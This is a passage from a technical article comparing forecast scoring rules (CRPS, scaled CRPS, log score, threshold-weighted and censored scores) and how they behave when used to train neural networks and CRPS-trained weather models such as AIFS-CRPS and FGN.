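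This can decide which of two forecasters scores better. Suppose forecaster A gives the right σ for the precise quantity and a σ that is 30% too large for the uncertain one, while forecaster B gives twice the right σ for the precise quantity and the right σ for the uncertain one. Averaged over the two quantities, A's error worsens the CRPS by 0.0055 and B's worsens it by 0.0046, so B wins. The same errors worsen the log score by 0.03 for A and 0.16 for B, so A wins easily on that score.

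Bolin and Wallin found a more extreme case in pedestrian counts for 227 street segments in Stockholm. Removing the roughly 20 segments with the highest expected counts halved the average CRPS of their regression model. A comparison of models on the full data would therefore depend heavily on those segments.

The average CRPS gives more weight to more uncertain cases, and sometimes the user wants this. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease cases by county, where weighting every county equally would give more importance to people in small counties. An electricity company that pays for each megawatt-hour of error also has reason to weight its most uncertain days heavily. But a national weather service may care as much about relative accuracy at a calm inland station as at an exposed coastal one, and the average CRPS would then give the coastal station too much weight.

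Their remedy is the scaled CRPS. With lower values better, it is

$$\mathrm{SCRPS}(F,y)=\frac{\mathrm E|X-y|}{\mathrm E|X-X'|}+\tfrac12\log\mathrm E|X-X'| ,$$

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. Dividing by the forecast's own spread puts the error in relative terms, and the logarithm stops a forecaster from gaining by inflating that spread. The score is proper and needs only samples, like the CRPS. It does need some spread, so it cannot grade a point forecast or an ensemble whose members all agree.

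Unlike the CRPS, the scaled CRPS also penalizes a forecast that is too narrow more than one that is too wide. In the Gaussian case, doubling σ worsens the score by 0.14 and halving it worsens the score by 0.23. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin, 2023) compares two forecasters in a simulation where the outcomes followed an exponential distribution whose scale varied from case to case. One forecaster knew each scale but overstated it by 80%, and the other ignored it and always issued the long-run distribution. With moderate variation in the scale, the CRPS of the overstated forecast was 23% above the ideal and that of the long-run forecast was 14% above. On the scaled CRPS, the overstated forecast did slightly better than the long-run forecast.

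However, someone who fits a forecast by the scaled CRPS gives up the limit on outliers. For a Gaussian with one σ, the condition becomes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i\,[2\Phi(z_i)-1]=\frac1{\sqrt\pi},$$

and each term is close to |z| when the error is large. One error of 6 among 100 raises σ by 6.5%, compared with 2.1% for the ordinary CRPS and 16% for maximum likelihood. In the contaminated-normal example, the fitted σ is 1.20, between the CRPS value of 1.08 and the maximum likelihood value of 1.48.

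Forecasters often try to adjust for difficulty with a skill score, which measures the improvement over a reference such as the long-run climate. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, because the reference's score also depends on the outcome. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that, for one common version based on the Brier score, the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible with many independent forecasts. Skill scores are therefore reasonable for reporting results over a long test, but poor for grading single forecasts.

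A forecaster who skips the most uncertain cases will usually have a lower average on both scores without forecasting any better. Buchweitz and colleagues note that in one analysis, only 28 of 71 Covid-19 forecasters submitted full forecasts for at least 60% of the weeks. A fair comparison uses only the cases that all the forecasters covered.

### The case for the log score

The log score is local: it depends on the forecast only through the density at the value that occurred. José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only this density should count when judging a scientist's conclusions. He also showed that, under mild conditions, the log score is the only proper local score, apart from rescaling and added terms that do not depend on the forecast. Scores that also use the slope of the density, such as the Hyvärinen score, fall outside his definition of local. An older proof of uniqueness for forecasts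 of more than two categories assumed that the score is a smooth function of the probability, but McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* shows that this assumption is unnecessary. Benedetti's *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification* (2010) derives the log score from three requirements: locality, strict propriety and scores that add up across forecasts.

Without locality, a forecaster can assign a higher probability than a rival to what happened and still score worse. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, points out that students graded this way would probably think it unfair. He also stresses that log scores are linked to evidence, because the difference between two forecasters' total log scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, the factor by which the data should shift the odds between them. In the contaminated-normal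 example, the maximum likelihood Gaussian beats the CRPS Gaussian on log score by an average of 0.126 per forecast. Over 100 independent forecasts, that lead corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 300,000 to 1 in its favour.

When a forecast has two peaks, the CRPS can rate an outcome between them as better than an outcome at one of them. Suppose a front will arrive either before or after noon, and the forecast for noon is an equal mixture of N(10, 1) and N(20, 1), in degrees Celsius. If the temperature is 20°C, at a peak, the CRPS is 2.62. If it is 15°C, which had almost no probability under the forecast, the CRPS is better, at 2.22. The log score ranks the two outcomes the other way, with 1.6 at 20°C and 13.4 at 15°C. Du, in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020), considers the CRPS's better scores for outcomes near the forecast median a serious reason for concern.

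Comparing two forecasters shows why the point is disputed. On the day that reaches 20°C, a rival who issued N(18, 1) gave that temperature only about a quarter of the density that the two-peaked forecast did, but gets a better CRPS, 1.45. Someone who heats a building may agree with that ranking, because everything the rival considered likely was close to 20°C. But if the two-peaked forecast is the true distribution, it scores clearly better over many days, averaging 2.78 against the rival's 4.49. The worse forecast can still score better on individual days and over short records, where luck matters most.

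Another of Du's arguments for the log score is that a smooth change of variable does not affect how it ranks forecasters. If an energy company converts forecasts of wind speed into forecasts of a smooth, increasing function of wind speed, every forecaster's log score changes by the same amount for any given outcome. The CRPS ranking can change, because the conversion alters the distances between values. Du recommends always including the log score in an evaluation.

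The most disputed property of the log score is how severely it penalises a forecaster who gave a near-zero probability to what happened. Roulston, in *The Logarithmic Scoring Rule a.k.a. “ignorance”*, measures the score in bits of information and shows the limiting case. If the forecaster gave the event zero probability, the penalty is infinite and no later success can make up for it. Supporters such as Benedetti think this makes forecasters consider every possible event carefully. Someone who relied on a forecast that called a flood impossible might well agree that the forecaster had failed completely.

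The economist Reinhard Selten objected that very small probabilities are hard to assess, and that forecasters may choose them arbitrarily just to avoid an infinite penalty. In *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998), he shows that four properties he considers desirable lead to the quadratic score instead. One is neutrality, which Bickel describes as requiring the same penalty for forecasting r when the truth is p as for forecasting p when the truth is r.

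Neutrality is hard to defend for rare events. Forecasting zero for an event with a true probability of 1% may leave people unprepared, while forecasting 1% for an event that cannot happen may only waste a little effort. The CRPS is also neutral, and this symmetry is one of the two steps in the proof that it favours forecasts that are too narrow. A forecaster who thinks overconfidence is the worse mistake therefore has reason to reject neutrality.

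Selten's practical complaint has more force, since nobody can verify whether a six-standard-deviation error has a probability of one in a million or one in a billion. A forecaster can reduce the problem by giving a small weight to a wider distribution, to allow for some ignorance. Mixing N(0, 1) with 1% of N(0, 25) raises the log score by at most 0.01 on any day, but lowers the score for an outcome of 6 from 18.9 to 7.9. If a large error came from a faulty reading, though, the log score will still penalise the better forecast.

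Rounded observations cause a different problem. If a station reports whole degrees, a forecaster can put narrow spikes of density on whole numbers and lower the log score without knowing anything more about the weather. Gneiting and Raftery report that this happened in a 2005 forecasting competition. Organisers can prevent it by scoring the probability of the rounding interval, such as 18.5 to 19.5°C, instead of the density.

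The choice of score often makes little difference. In five years of Stanford examinations in which 1,030 students assigned probabilities to multiple-choice answers, Bickel found a rank correlation of 0.991 between total log and quadratic scores. For single questions, the correlation was as low as 0.906. The two scores are more likely to disagree when rare events matter, which is also when the log score's strictness is most useful.

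### Why the average CRPS says little about extreme tails

The CRPS adds up Brier scores for every threshold. Suppose outcomes exceed one of these thresholds with probability p. A correct forecast has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), and a forecast of zero probability has an expected score of p. The difference is p², so forecasting zero makes the score worse by a fraction of only about p, or 1% for an event that happens once in 100 forecasts.

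The next table shows what this means for the contaminated-normal example, with large-sample average scores.

| Forecast | CRPS | Log score | Forecast probability of an error larger than 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.709 | 1.60 | 1 in 63 |
| Student's t, maximum likelihood | 0.710 | 1.61 | 1 in 120 |
| Gaussian, CRPS (σ = 1.08) | 0.710 | 1.94 | 1 in 280,000 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.711 | 2.02 | 1 in 1.7 million |
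| Gaussian, maximum likelihood (σ = 1.48) | 0.727 | 1.81 | 1 in 1,300 |

The Gaussian with σ = 1 leaves out the wide component, yet its CRPS is only 0.24% worse than the true distribution's. The maximum likelihood Gaussian has the worst CRPS because it is too wide in the middle, although it describes large errors far better than the other Gaussians. The log score separates the forecasts much more clearly than the CRPS does.

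A general formula shows why the numbers are small. If the true distribution is a mixture (1 − ε)F₁ + εF₂, issuing F₁ alone raises the expected CRPS by ε²∫(F₁ − F₂)² over issuing the mixture. Here ε is 0.05 and the integral is 0.68, so the increase is 0.0017. Halving the share of wide errors would cut the increase to a quarter of that.

Related results by Taillardat, and by Brehmer and Strokorb, limit what average scores can establish. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues explain that one can take any true distribution and mix in a tiny share of one with a heavier tail. This barely changes the expected score but completely changes the extreme value index, which describes how slowly the far tail decays. The critics conclude that average scores may be unsuitable for extremes. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues reply that the same construction can give a forecast any variance with almost no change in score, yet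 people still score ordinary forecasts. If the added share is so small that it would probably not appear in the record, no method can detect it from the data.

Their reply is convincing for events that occur in the record, such as yearly maximum rainfall over several decades. It is less convincing for an engineer who needs the size of a once-in-1,000-years flood, because that estimate depends on an assumption about the tail that can't be checked with any score.

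### What tail-weighted scores add

A score that emphasises extremes by counting only the days when one occurred is improper. A forecaster graded only on days above 30°C does best by forecasting more than 30°C every day. Sebastian Lerch and others have called this pressure to exaggerate the forecaster's dilemma.

The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids this by putting the weight on the thresholds instead of the outcomes:

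$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int w(x)\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\bigr)^2dx .$$

If w is 1 above a limit u and 0 below it, the score includes only the yes-or-no forecasts for thresholds above u. Ordinary days still count, because a forecaster who predicted a high chance of exceeding u gets a worse score when the outcome stays below u. To calculate the score from samples, one replaces every simulated or observed value below u with u and then computes the usual CRPS.

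The censored likelihood score addresses the same problem with logarithms. It is −log f(y) if the outcome y is above u and −log F(u) otherwise, so it rewards a good forecast of both the chance of exceeding u and the size of the excess. The table compares the two scores in the contaminated-normal example, for errors above u = 3.

| Forecast | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Censored likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
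| True distribution | 0.0422 | 0.11 |
| Gaussian, maximum likelihood | 0.0424 | 0.18 |
| Gaussian, CRPS | 0.0425 | 0.28 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.0425 | 0.32 |

Weighting the CRPS reverses its ranking of the two fitted Gaussians, because the weighted score no longer penalizes the maximum likelihood forecast for being too wide in the middle. The differences remain below 1%, since each threshold still contributes a squared difference in probability. The censored likelihood score is far more sensitive, but it requires a density and depends on the few outcomes above u.

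Neither score can distinguish forecasts that differ only below u, so each should be used alongside an ordinary score. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues describe one option, a weight of 1 everywhere plus an extra 1 above u, which adds the ordinary CRPS and the threshold-weighted CRPS together. They also advise that the user of the forecasts, rather than the forecaster, should ideally choose the weight. The weight is best fixed before anyone sees the results, because a forecaster could otherwise search for a threshold that makes a favoured model look better.

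The threshold-weighted CRPS depends on scale, as the ordinary CRPS does. If extreme rainfall is twice as variable in one region as in another, errors in the more variable region dominate the average score. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues argue that this weighting can be wrong for rainfall, because local infrastructure is adapted to local extremes and accuracy matters equally everywhere. They scale the threshold-weighted CRPS in the same way as the scaled CRPS, which removes most of the imbalance in their simulations.

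Some dangerous events are not extreme in any one variable. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) gives the example of moderate weather hazards that together cause serious damage, and develops weighted scores for joint forecasts of several variables. *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* generalises censoring so that a forecaster can focus any strictly proper score on a chosen region.

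### A procedure for judging a forecast

The forecaster should first set aside data that are not used to fit or choose the distribution. For weather forecasts, whole months or years are better than random days, because neighbouring days have similar weather. The held-out period should include every season in which people will use the forecast, and each candidate should forecast the same cases.

The forecaster next calculates both the log score and the CRPS for every case, then compares two candidates by the average difference in each score and its standard error. The standard error can be estimated by resampling whole days, or longer blocks if the errors persist. In the contaminated-normal example with 1,000 independent errors, the maximum likelihood Gaussian has the better log score by 0.126, with a standard error of 0.061. The CRPS Gaussian has the better CRPS by 0.017, with a standard error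 of about 0.003. The log-score difference is harder to establish because it depends mostly on a few large errors, so the forecaster should look at those cases individually.

The two scores often favour different forecasts, as they do here, partly because each fit tends to do best on the score it minimised. The disagreement often means that one forecast is too wide in the middle or that the other is too narrow in the tails, and coverage can show which. The forecaster should check at least the 50%, 90% and 99% intervals. With 1,000 independent errors, the standard error of the coverage is about 1.6 percentage points for a correct 50% interval and about 0.3 for a correct 99% interval. In the contaminated-normal example, the maximum likelihood forecast is much too wide in the middle and both forecasts are too narrow at 99%, which suggests a heavier-tailed distribution.

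If the scale varies from case to case, the forecaster should repeat the coverage check separately for the narrowest and widest forecasts, and examine the PIT histogram for faults that don't show up in the coverage of the chosen intervals. If relative accuracy matters equally in easy and hard cases, the forecaster should also break down the average CRPS by forecast width or report the scaled CRPS beside it.

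When extremes matter, the simplest check of the tail is to add up the forecast probabilities of exceeding each high threshold that would trigger a decision, and compare the total with the number of exceedances observed. In 1,000 errors from the contaminated-normal example, about 16 will be larger than 5. The maximum likelihood Gaussian implies 0.8 and the CRPS Gaussian 0.004, so both clearly fail, while the Student's t implies about 8. A censored likelihood score can then compare the forecasts that pass this check. If the held-out record contains no exceedances of a threshold and the forecasts imply almost none, the check provides no useful evidence about the tail, and the forecaster needs a longer record or data pooled from comparable stations.

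## Fitting spread with neural networks

A nonhomogeneous regression uses a few coefficients to describe how σ varies. A neural network may have millions, so it can give almost every combination of predictors its own centre and scale. One large error can then greatly widen the forecasts for a small group of similar cases. Poor training can also leave forecasts too wide, even when the data contain no outliers.

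### A network with two outputs

The network takes the predictors for one case, passes them through layers of adjustable weights, and outputs μ and σ. An exponential or similar function keeps σ positive. To train the network, the software takes a small batch of past cases, calculates their average score, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers that average fastest, repeating this thousands or millions of times. Each case's effect on the weights depends on the derivatives of its score with respect to μ and σ, so two scores with the same minimum can lead to very different networks.

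The Gaussian log score is the usual choice for fitting spread with neural networks. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, call it the de facto standard.

Roordink and Hess's warning about outliers in models with a varying scale applies to these networks. In the earlier example of stormy and calm days, one large error multiplied the estimated σ for storms by 2.1 under maximum likelihood and by 1.27 under the CRPS. The forecaster defined the two groups in that example, but a network can form equally small groups by itself, and the forecaster may not notice.

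The same flexibility can also make σ too small. A network with many weights can fit its training data so closely that its errors are smaller there than on new cases. If the training errors are half as large, σ will be about half the right value, and a nominal 90% interval will cover only 59% of Gaussian outcomes. Seitzer and colleagues describe overconfident variances as a known problem of likelihood training. A network's forecasts can therefore be too wide for some cases and too narrow for others.

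### How a large σ slows the learning of the centre

The derivative of the Gaussian log score with respect to the centre is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LogS}}{\partial\mu}=-\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

With one σ for all cases, the factor 1/σ² is constant and the fitted centre is the least-squares estimate. In a network, the factor differs between cases. Early in training, the centres are poor and σ grows to match the errors. Where the centre improves first, σ shrinks and those cases influence the network's weights more. The other cases keep a large σ and have little influence, so their centres may stay poor and their forecasts too wide.

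Seitzer and colleagues demonstrated this with a sine curve, y = 0.4 sin(2πx), plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01. A network that minimised squared error found the best possible centre in about 100,000 updates. A network trained with the Gaussian log score still fitted part of the curve badly after 10 million updates. Changing the optimiser or the network's architecture did not solve the problem.

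Where a network fits a flat line through such a wave, its typical error is 0.28, so σ settles near 0.28 instead of 0.01. The forecast variance is then about 800 times too large, and the gradient that moves the centre is about 1/800 of what the same error would produce in a well-fitted region. Seitzer and colleagues compare this to sampling the difficult cases less often. In their experiment, the effective probability of drawing a point from the badly fitted region fell from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

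The correct centre and scale still have the best expected log score, so the failure comes from training, not from an improper score. It can happen without heavy tails, since the noise in the experiment was Gaussian.

Weighting by 1/σ² is useful when σ measures real noise. In the earlier example with σ values of 0.5, 1 and 2, it gives the most precise estimate of a constant shift in all the centres. The CRPS is 77% efficient here, while least squares, which weights every case equally, is only 41% efficient. The weighting can also improve point forecasts. *Halo* (2026) reports that networks made better point forecasts when they learned the scale as well as the centre, and *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) notes a similar benefit for networks that approximate particle physics calculations.

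A large σ can reflect either noise or a poor fit, and the log score treats both the same way. When Seitzer and colleagues used the log score to train networks to predict how an object slides, the networks gave high uncertainty to the most important cases, those with nontrivial physical interactions. As a result, those cases had little effect on training.

### Changing the weight of each case

Their remedy, called β-NLL (NLL stands for negative log-likelihood), multiplies each case's log score by σ to the power 2β. The software treats this multiplier as a constant when it calculates derivatives, so the network can't lower the loss just by shrinking it. The derivative for the centre becomes

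$$-\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma^{\,2-2\beta}} .$$

With β = 0 this is the ordinary log score, and with β = 1 the centre learns as it would under squared error. At β = 0.5 the weight is 1/σ, and Seitzer and colleagues found that this setting generally gave the best compromise between an accurate centre and a good log score.

The table gives their test results for the sliding object and for a simulated robot arm that picks up and places objects. It includes results for networks that used a Student's t likelihood.

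| Training loss | Sliding object: root-mean-square error | Sliding object: log score | Robot arm: root-mean-square error | Robot arm: log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian log score (β = 0) | 0.0192 | −7.97 | 0.00163 | −18.72 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.0064 | −9.28 | 0.00096 | −24.68 |
| β = 1 | 0.0074 | −6.58 | 0.00102 | −21.32 |
| Student's t log score | 0.0155 | −11.30 | 0.00117 | −30.44 |

The Student's t had the best log scores here, but its centres were less accurate than those from β = 0.5. Its derivative for the centre explains why:

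$$-\frac{(\nu+1)(y-\mu)}{\nu\sigma^2+(y-\mu)^2}.$$

When σ is large compared with the error, this also shrinks as 1/σ². A heavier-tailed distribution limits the effect of outliers, but it does not correct a poor fit in regions where σ is already large.

β-NLL did not always improve the centre. On a dataset of about 300 yacht measurements, the root-mean-square error rose from 1.22 at β = 0 to 2.35 at β = 0.5, though results varied widely between runs. Across 12 standard datasets, networks trained only on squared error always had the most accurate centre or one statistically indistinguishable from it, but they do not estimate σ.

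Researchers have since proposed other ways to separate the two tasks. One of them, Faithful, trains the centre separately from the log score and stops the derivatives for σ from changing the layers that both outputs share. *CAAL* (2026) uses Faithful and β-NLL as baselines.

These methods do not eliminate overconfidence. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) tested β-NLL and a method adapted from Faithful on networks that infer a simulator's parameters from its output, and the networks remained overconfident with both. They still learned the variance from errors on the cases used to train the centre. Cross-fitting avoids this by using errors on held-out cases. β-NLL improved the log score by about 0.9, less than a tenth of the improvement from the paper's own method.

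### What the CRPS changes

Under the CRPS, the pull of a case on the centre is 2Φ(z) − 1. If the error is small compared with σ, this is approximately

$$0.80\,\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma},$$

so the pull shrinks as 1/σ instead of 1/σ². In the sine example, a small error in the badly fitted region then has about 1/28 of the pull it would have in a well-fitted one, compared with 1/800 under the log score.

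In practice, errors are larger where the fit is worse. The next table compares a well-fitted case with a badly fitted one, each with an error equal to its σ.

| Training loss | Pull on the centre when error and σ are 0.01 | Pull on the centre when error and σ are 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian log score | 100 | 3.6 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CRPS | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Half the squared error | 0.01 | 0.28 |

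The losses have different units, so values can be compared only within a row. The log score gives the well-fitted case 28 times as much influence as the badly fitted one, and squared error does the reverse. The CRPS gives both cases equal influence. Setting β = 0.5 weights small errors in nearly the same way as the CRPS, so its good results are indirect evidence that the CRPS would also help.

The CRPS does not remove the problem entirely. If σ is ten times the error, the pull on the centre is only 0.08, so a case whose σ is far too large still has little effect on the fitted centre. As in the weather regressions, precise cases also have less effect on the fitted scale. Overfitting also remains a problem, since minimising the CRPS will make σ too small if the training errors are too small.

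### The two losses on the same networks

Roordink and Hess trained networks by both methods to forecast several quantities at once. The ordinary CRPS handles only one quantity, so they developed a version called Conditional CRPS. For two pollutants, it scores each one's forecast with the CRPS, first on its own and then given the observed value of the other, and adds the four scores. With more than two quantities, it does the same for every pair.

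The researchers trained the same network architectures with each loss, assuming either a single Gaussian or a mixture of ten. They evaluated the forecasts with four measures on seven real datasets covering births, air quality and solar radiation, giving 28 comparisons for each assumed distribution. Conditional CRPS did better in 23 comparisons with the single Gaussian and in 18 with the mixture. The smaller lead with the mixture is consistent with the weather regressions, where the choice of loss mattered less when the distribution was more flexible.

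On the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several quantities, Conditional CRPS with the single Gaussian ranged from 0.6% worse to 7.4% better. This measure probably favoured Conditional CRPS somewhat, especially since the researchers also used it to select each network's settings. The other three measures were variogram scores, which compare the differences between the forecast quantities with the observed differences. None of the four directly measures whether the variances were too large.

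Outliers may not explain the whole difference. In a simulation with five quantities and nearly Gaussian errors, single-Gaussian networks trained on Conditional CRPS still did better on all four measures than those trained by maximum likelihood. With two quantities, maximum likelihood did better on three of the four. How training proceeds may therefore matter too.

*MVG-CRPS* (2024) makes the outlier argument for forecasts of many related series, although it describes the log score as growing exponentially with the error instead of quadratically. CRPS training also ranked above maximum likelihood in the 2026 experiments on chaotic systems mentioned earlier.

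### Networks that produce samples

A network can also avoid assuming a distribution. *Distribution-Free Data Uncertainty for Neural Network Regression* (Kelen, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that takes random numbers as input along with the predictors. Each set of random numbers produces a different possible outcome, and many outcomes together represent the forecast distribution. The network has no formula for its density, but the CRPS can be computed from samples alone. The researchers use the version of the sample formula that corrects for the limited number of draws.

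They compared this method with networks that output a mixture of Gaussians and minimise the log score. The table gives some of their results for single networks. Its sampling network is the version that attaches a weight to each draw.

| Dataset | Log score, mixture | Log score, samples | Root-mean-square error, mixture | Root-mean-square error, samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht (300 cases) | 0.26 | 0.07 | 1.97 | 0.96 |
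| Boston (500) | 2.52 | 2.40 | 3.73 | 3.07 |
| Energy (800) | 0.77 | 0.47 | 1.17 | 0.45 |
| Power (9,600) | 2.65 | 2.66 | 3.93 | 3.79 |
| Protein (45,700) | 2.00 | 2.22 | 3.96 | 3.76 |

The sampling network had the better log score on six of the nine datasets, even though it was trained to minimise the CRPS and its log score had to be computed from an estimated density. Its root-mean-square error was never higher than the other network's at the reported precision. Kelen and colleagues attribute its more accurate centres to the absolute error in the CRPS formula. High-variance cases have little influence under the log score, which could also contribute, but the experiment cannot separate these causes because the two networks differ in architecture as well as loss.

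The mixture's biggest win, on a dataset of wine ratings, was misleading. Its log score was −3.48, compared with 0.90 for the sampling network, because the ratings take only six values and the mixture had placed very narrow spikes on them. The log score has the same weakness with rounded weather observations.

Training the sampling networks took about twice as long as training the mixtures. When Kelen and colleagues pooled samples from several networks, the forecasts were well calibrated on seven datasets but too wide on the other two. The forecasts for those two were also too wide on the training data, so the researchers suspect a training problem, such as overly large steps. A network trained to minimise the CRPS can therefore still produce forecasts that are too wide.

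### Weather models trained on the CRPS

Several global weather models use the same approach on a much larger scale. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes an ECMWF model with 229 million weights. The model takes two recent states of the atmosphere and random noise, and produces the state six hours later. Feeding its output back in extends the forecast, and running it repeatedly with fresh noise produces an ensemble.

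The researchers trained one version with four ensemble members and a more detailed version with only two. With two members, the corrected CRPS is zero if the outcome lies between them, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer one. Very wide forecasts are still penalized, because the members are random and both fall on the same side of the outcome about half the time, usually far from it.

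If one of the two members exactly matches the outcome, the other member's value has no effect on the corrected score. Lang and colleagues warn that the low-precision arithmetic used to train large networks can make this problem more likely, so they use an "almost fair" CRPS, which is 95% corrected score and 5% uncorrected score. For a Gaussian forecast of errors from N(0, 1), the almost fair score with two members reduces the fitted σ only to 0.95, whereas the uncorrected score would reduce it to 0.38.

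They chose the CRPS because of ensembles, not outliers. Earlier networks minimised squared error, which blurs the forecast because a storm in slightly the wrong place counts as two errors, one where it is missing and one where it should not be. Ensembles of such networks also tended to have too little spread. The CRPS is a proper score, so it rewards realistic spread. Each six-hour step also needs only one run of the network per member, whereas diffusion models, another common way to generate ensembles, refine each forecast from noise in several passes.

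AIFS-CRPS improved on ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by 5 to 20% for many measurements in the upper air, though it did worse in the stratosphere. It also remained stable in forecasts of up to 46 days. In December 2026, ECMWF announced experimental machine-learning forecasts up to six weeks ahead with a model called *AIFS-SUBS* (2026).

Google DeepMind's FGN is another model trained directly on the CRPS. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, call the CRPS a popular main measure for probabilistic weather forecasts. FGN is trained with two samples per case. It produces a 15-day forecast in just under a minute, eight times faster than GenCast, the company's earlier diffusion model. It also scored better than GenCast overall and predicted extremes at least as well.

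Other developers give similar practical reasons. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) explains that modelling the density directly would still require drawing samples from a complicated distribution, whereas a network that generates samples is often easier to train. *Swift* (2025) uses the CRPS to calibrate its ensemble, and *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) emphasises speed, since each member needs only one pass. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026), however, chose its form of the CRPS partly for robustness.

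By September 2026, training on the CRPS had become common enough that *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) treats CRPS-trained models as a separate family. One of them, U-Cast, uses a fairly simple network and matches GenCast and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at a resolution of 1.5 degrees. *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting* (2026) also trains its model to remove noise from weather data, but the model still generates each forecast step in one pass.

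Because the CRPS scores each location and variable separately, it doesn't directly measure whether the values in one ensemble member fit together. A model could forecast the right range of temperatures for each of two neighbouring towns but pair them unrealistically. FGN reduces this risk by using the same 32 random numbers across the map for each step of a member's forecast, so the whole map varies together. Alet and colleagues found that FGN usually reproduced the relationships between locations better than GenCast.

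CRPS training has not eliminated excess spread in these models either. Outside the tropics, AIFS-CRPS ensembles were too wide for several variables, including the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather. Lang and colleagues think the starting conditions are the likely cause. These came from the physics-based ensemble, which adds extra disturbances to make its spread large enough. AIFS-CRPS had smaller errors and probably did not need the extra disturbances. In early tests, changing their size made the forecasts more reliable.
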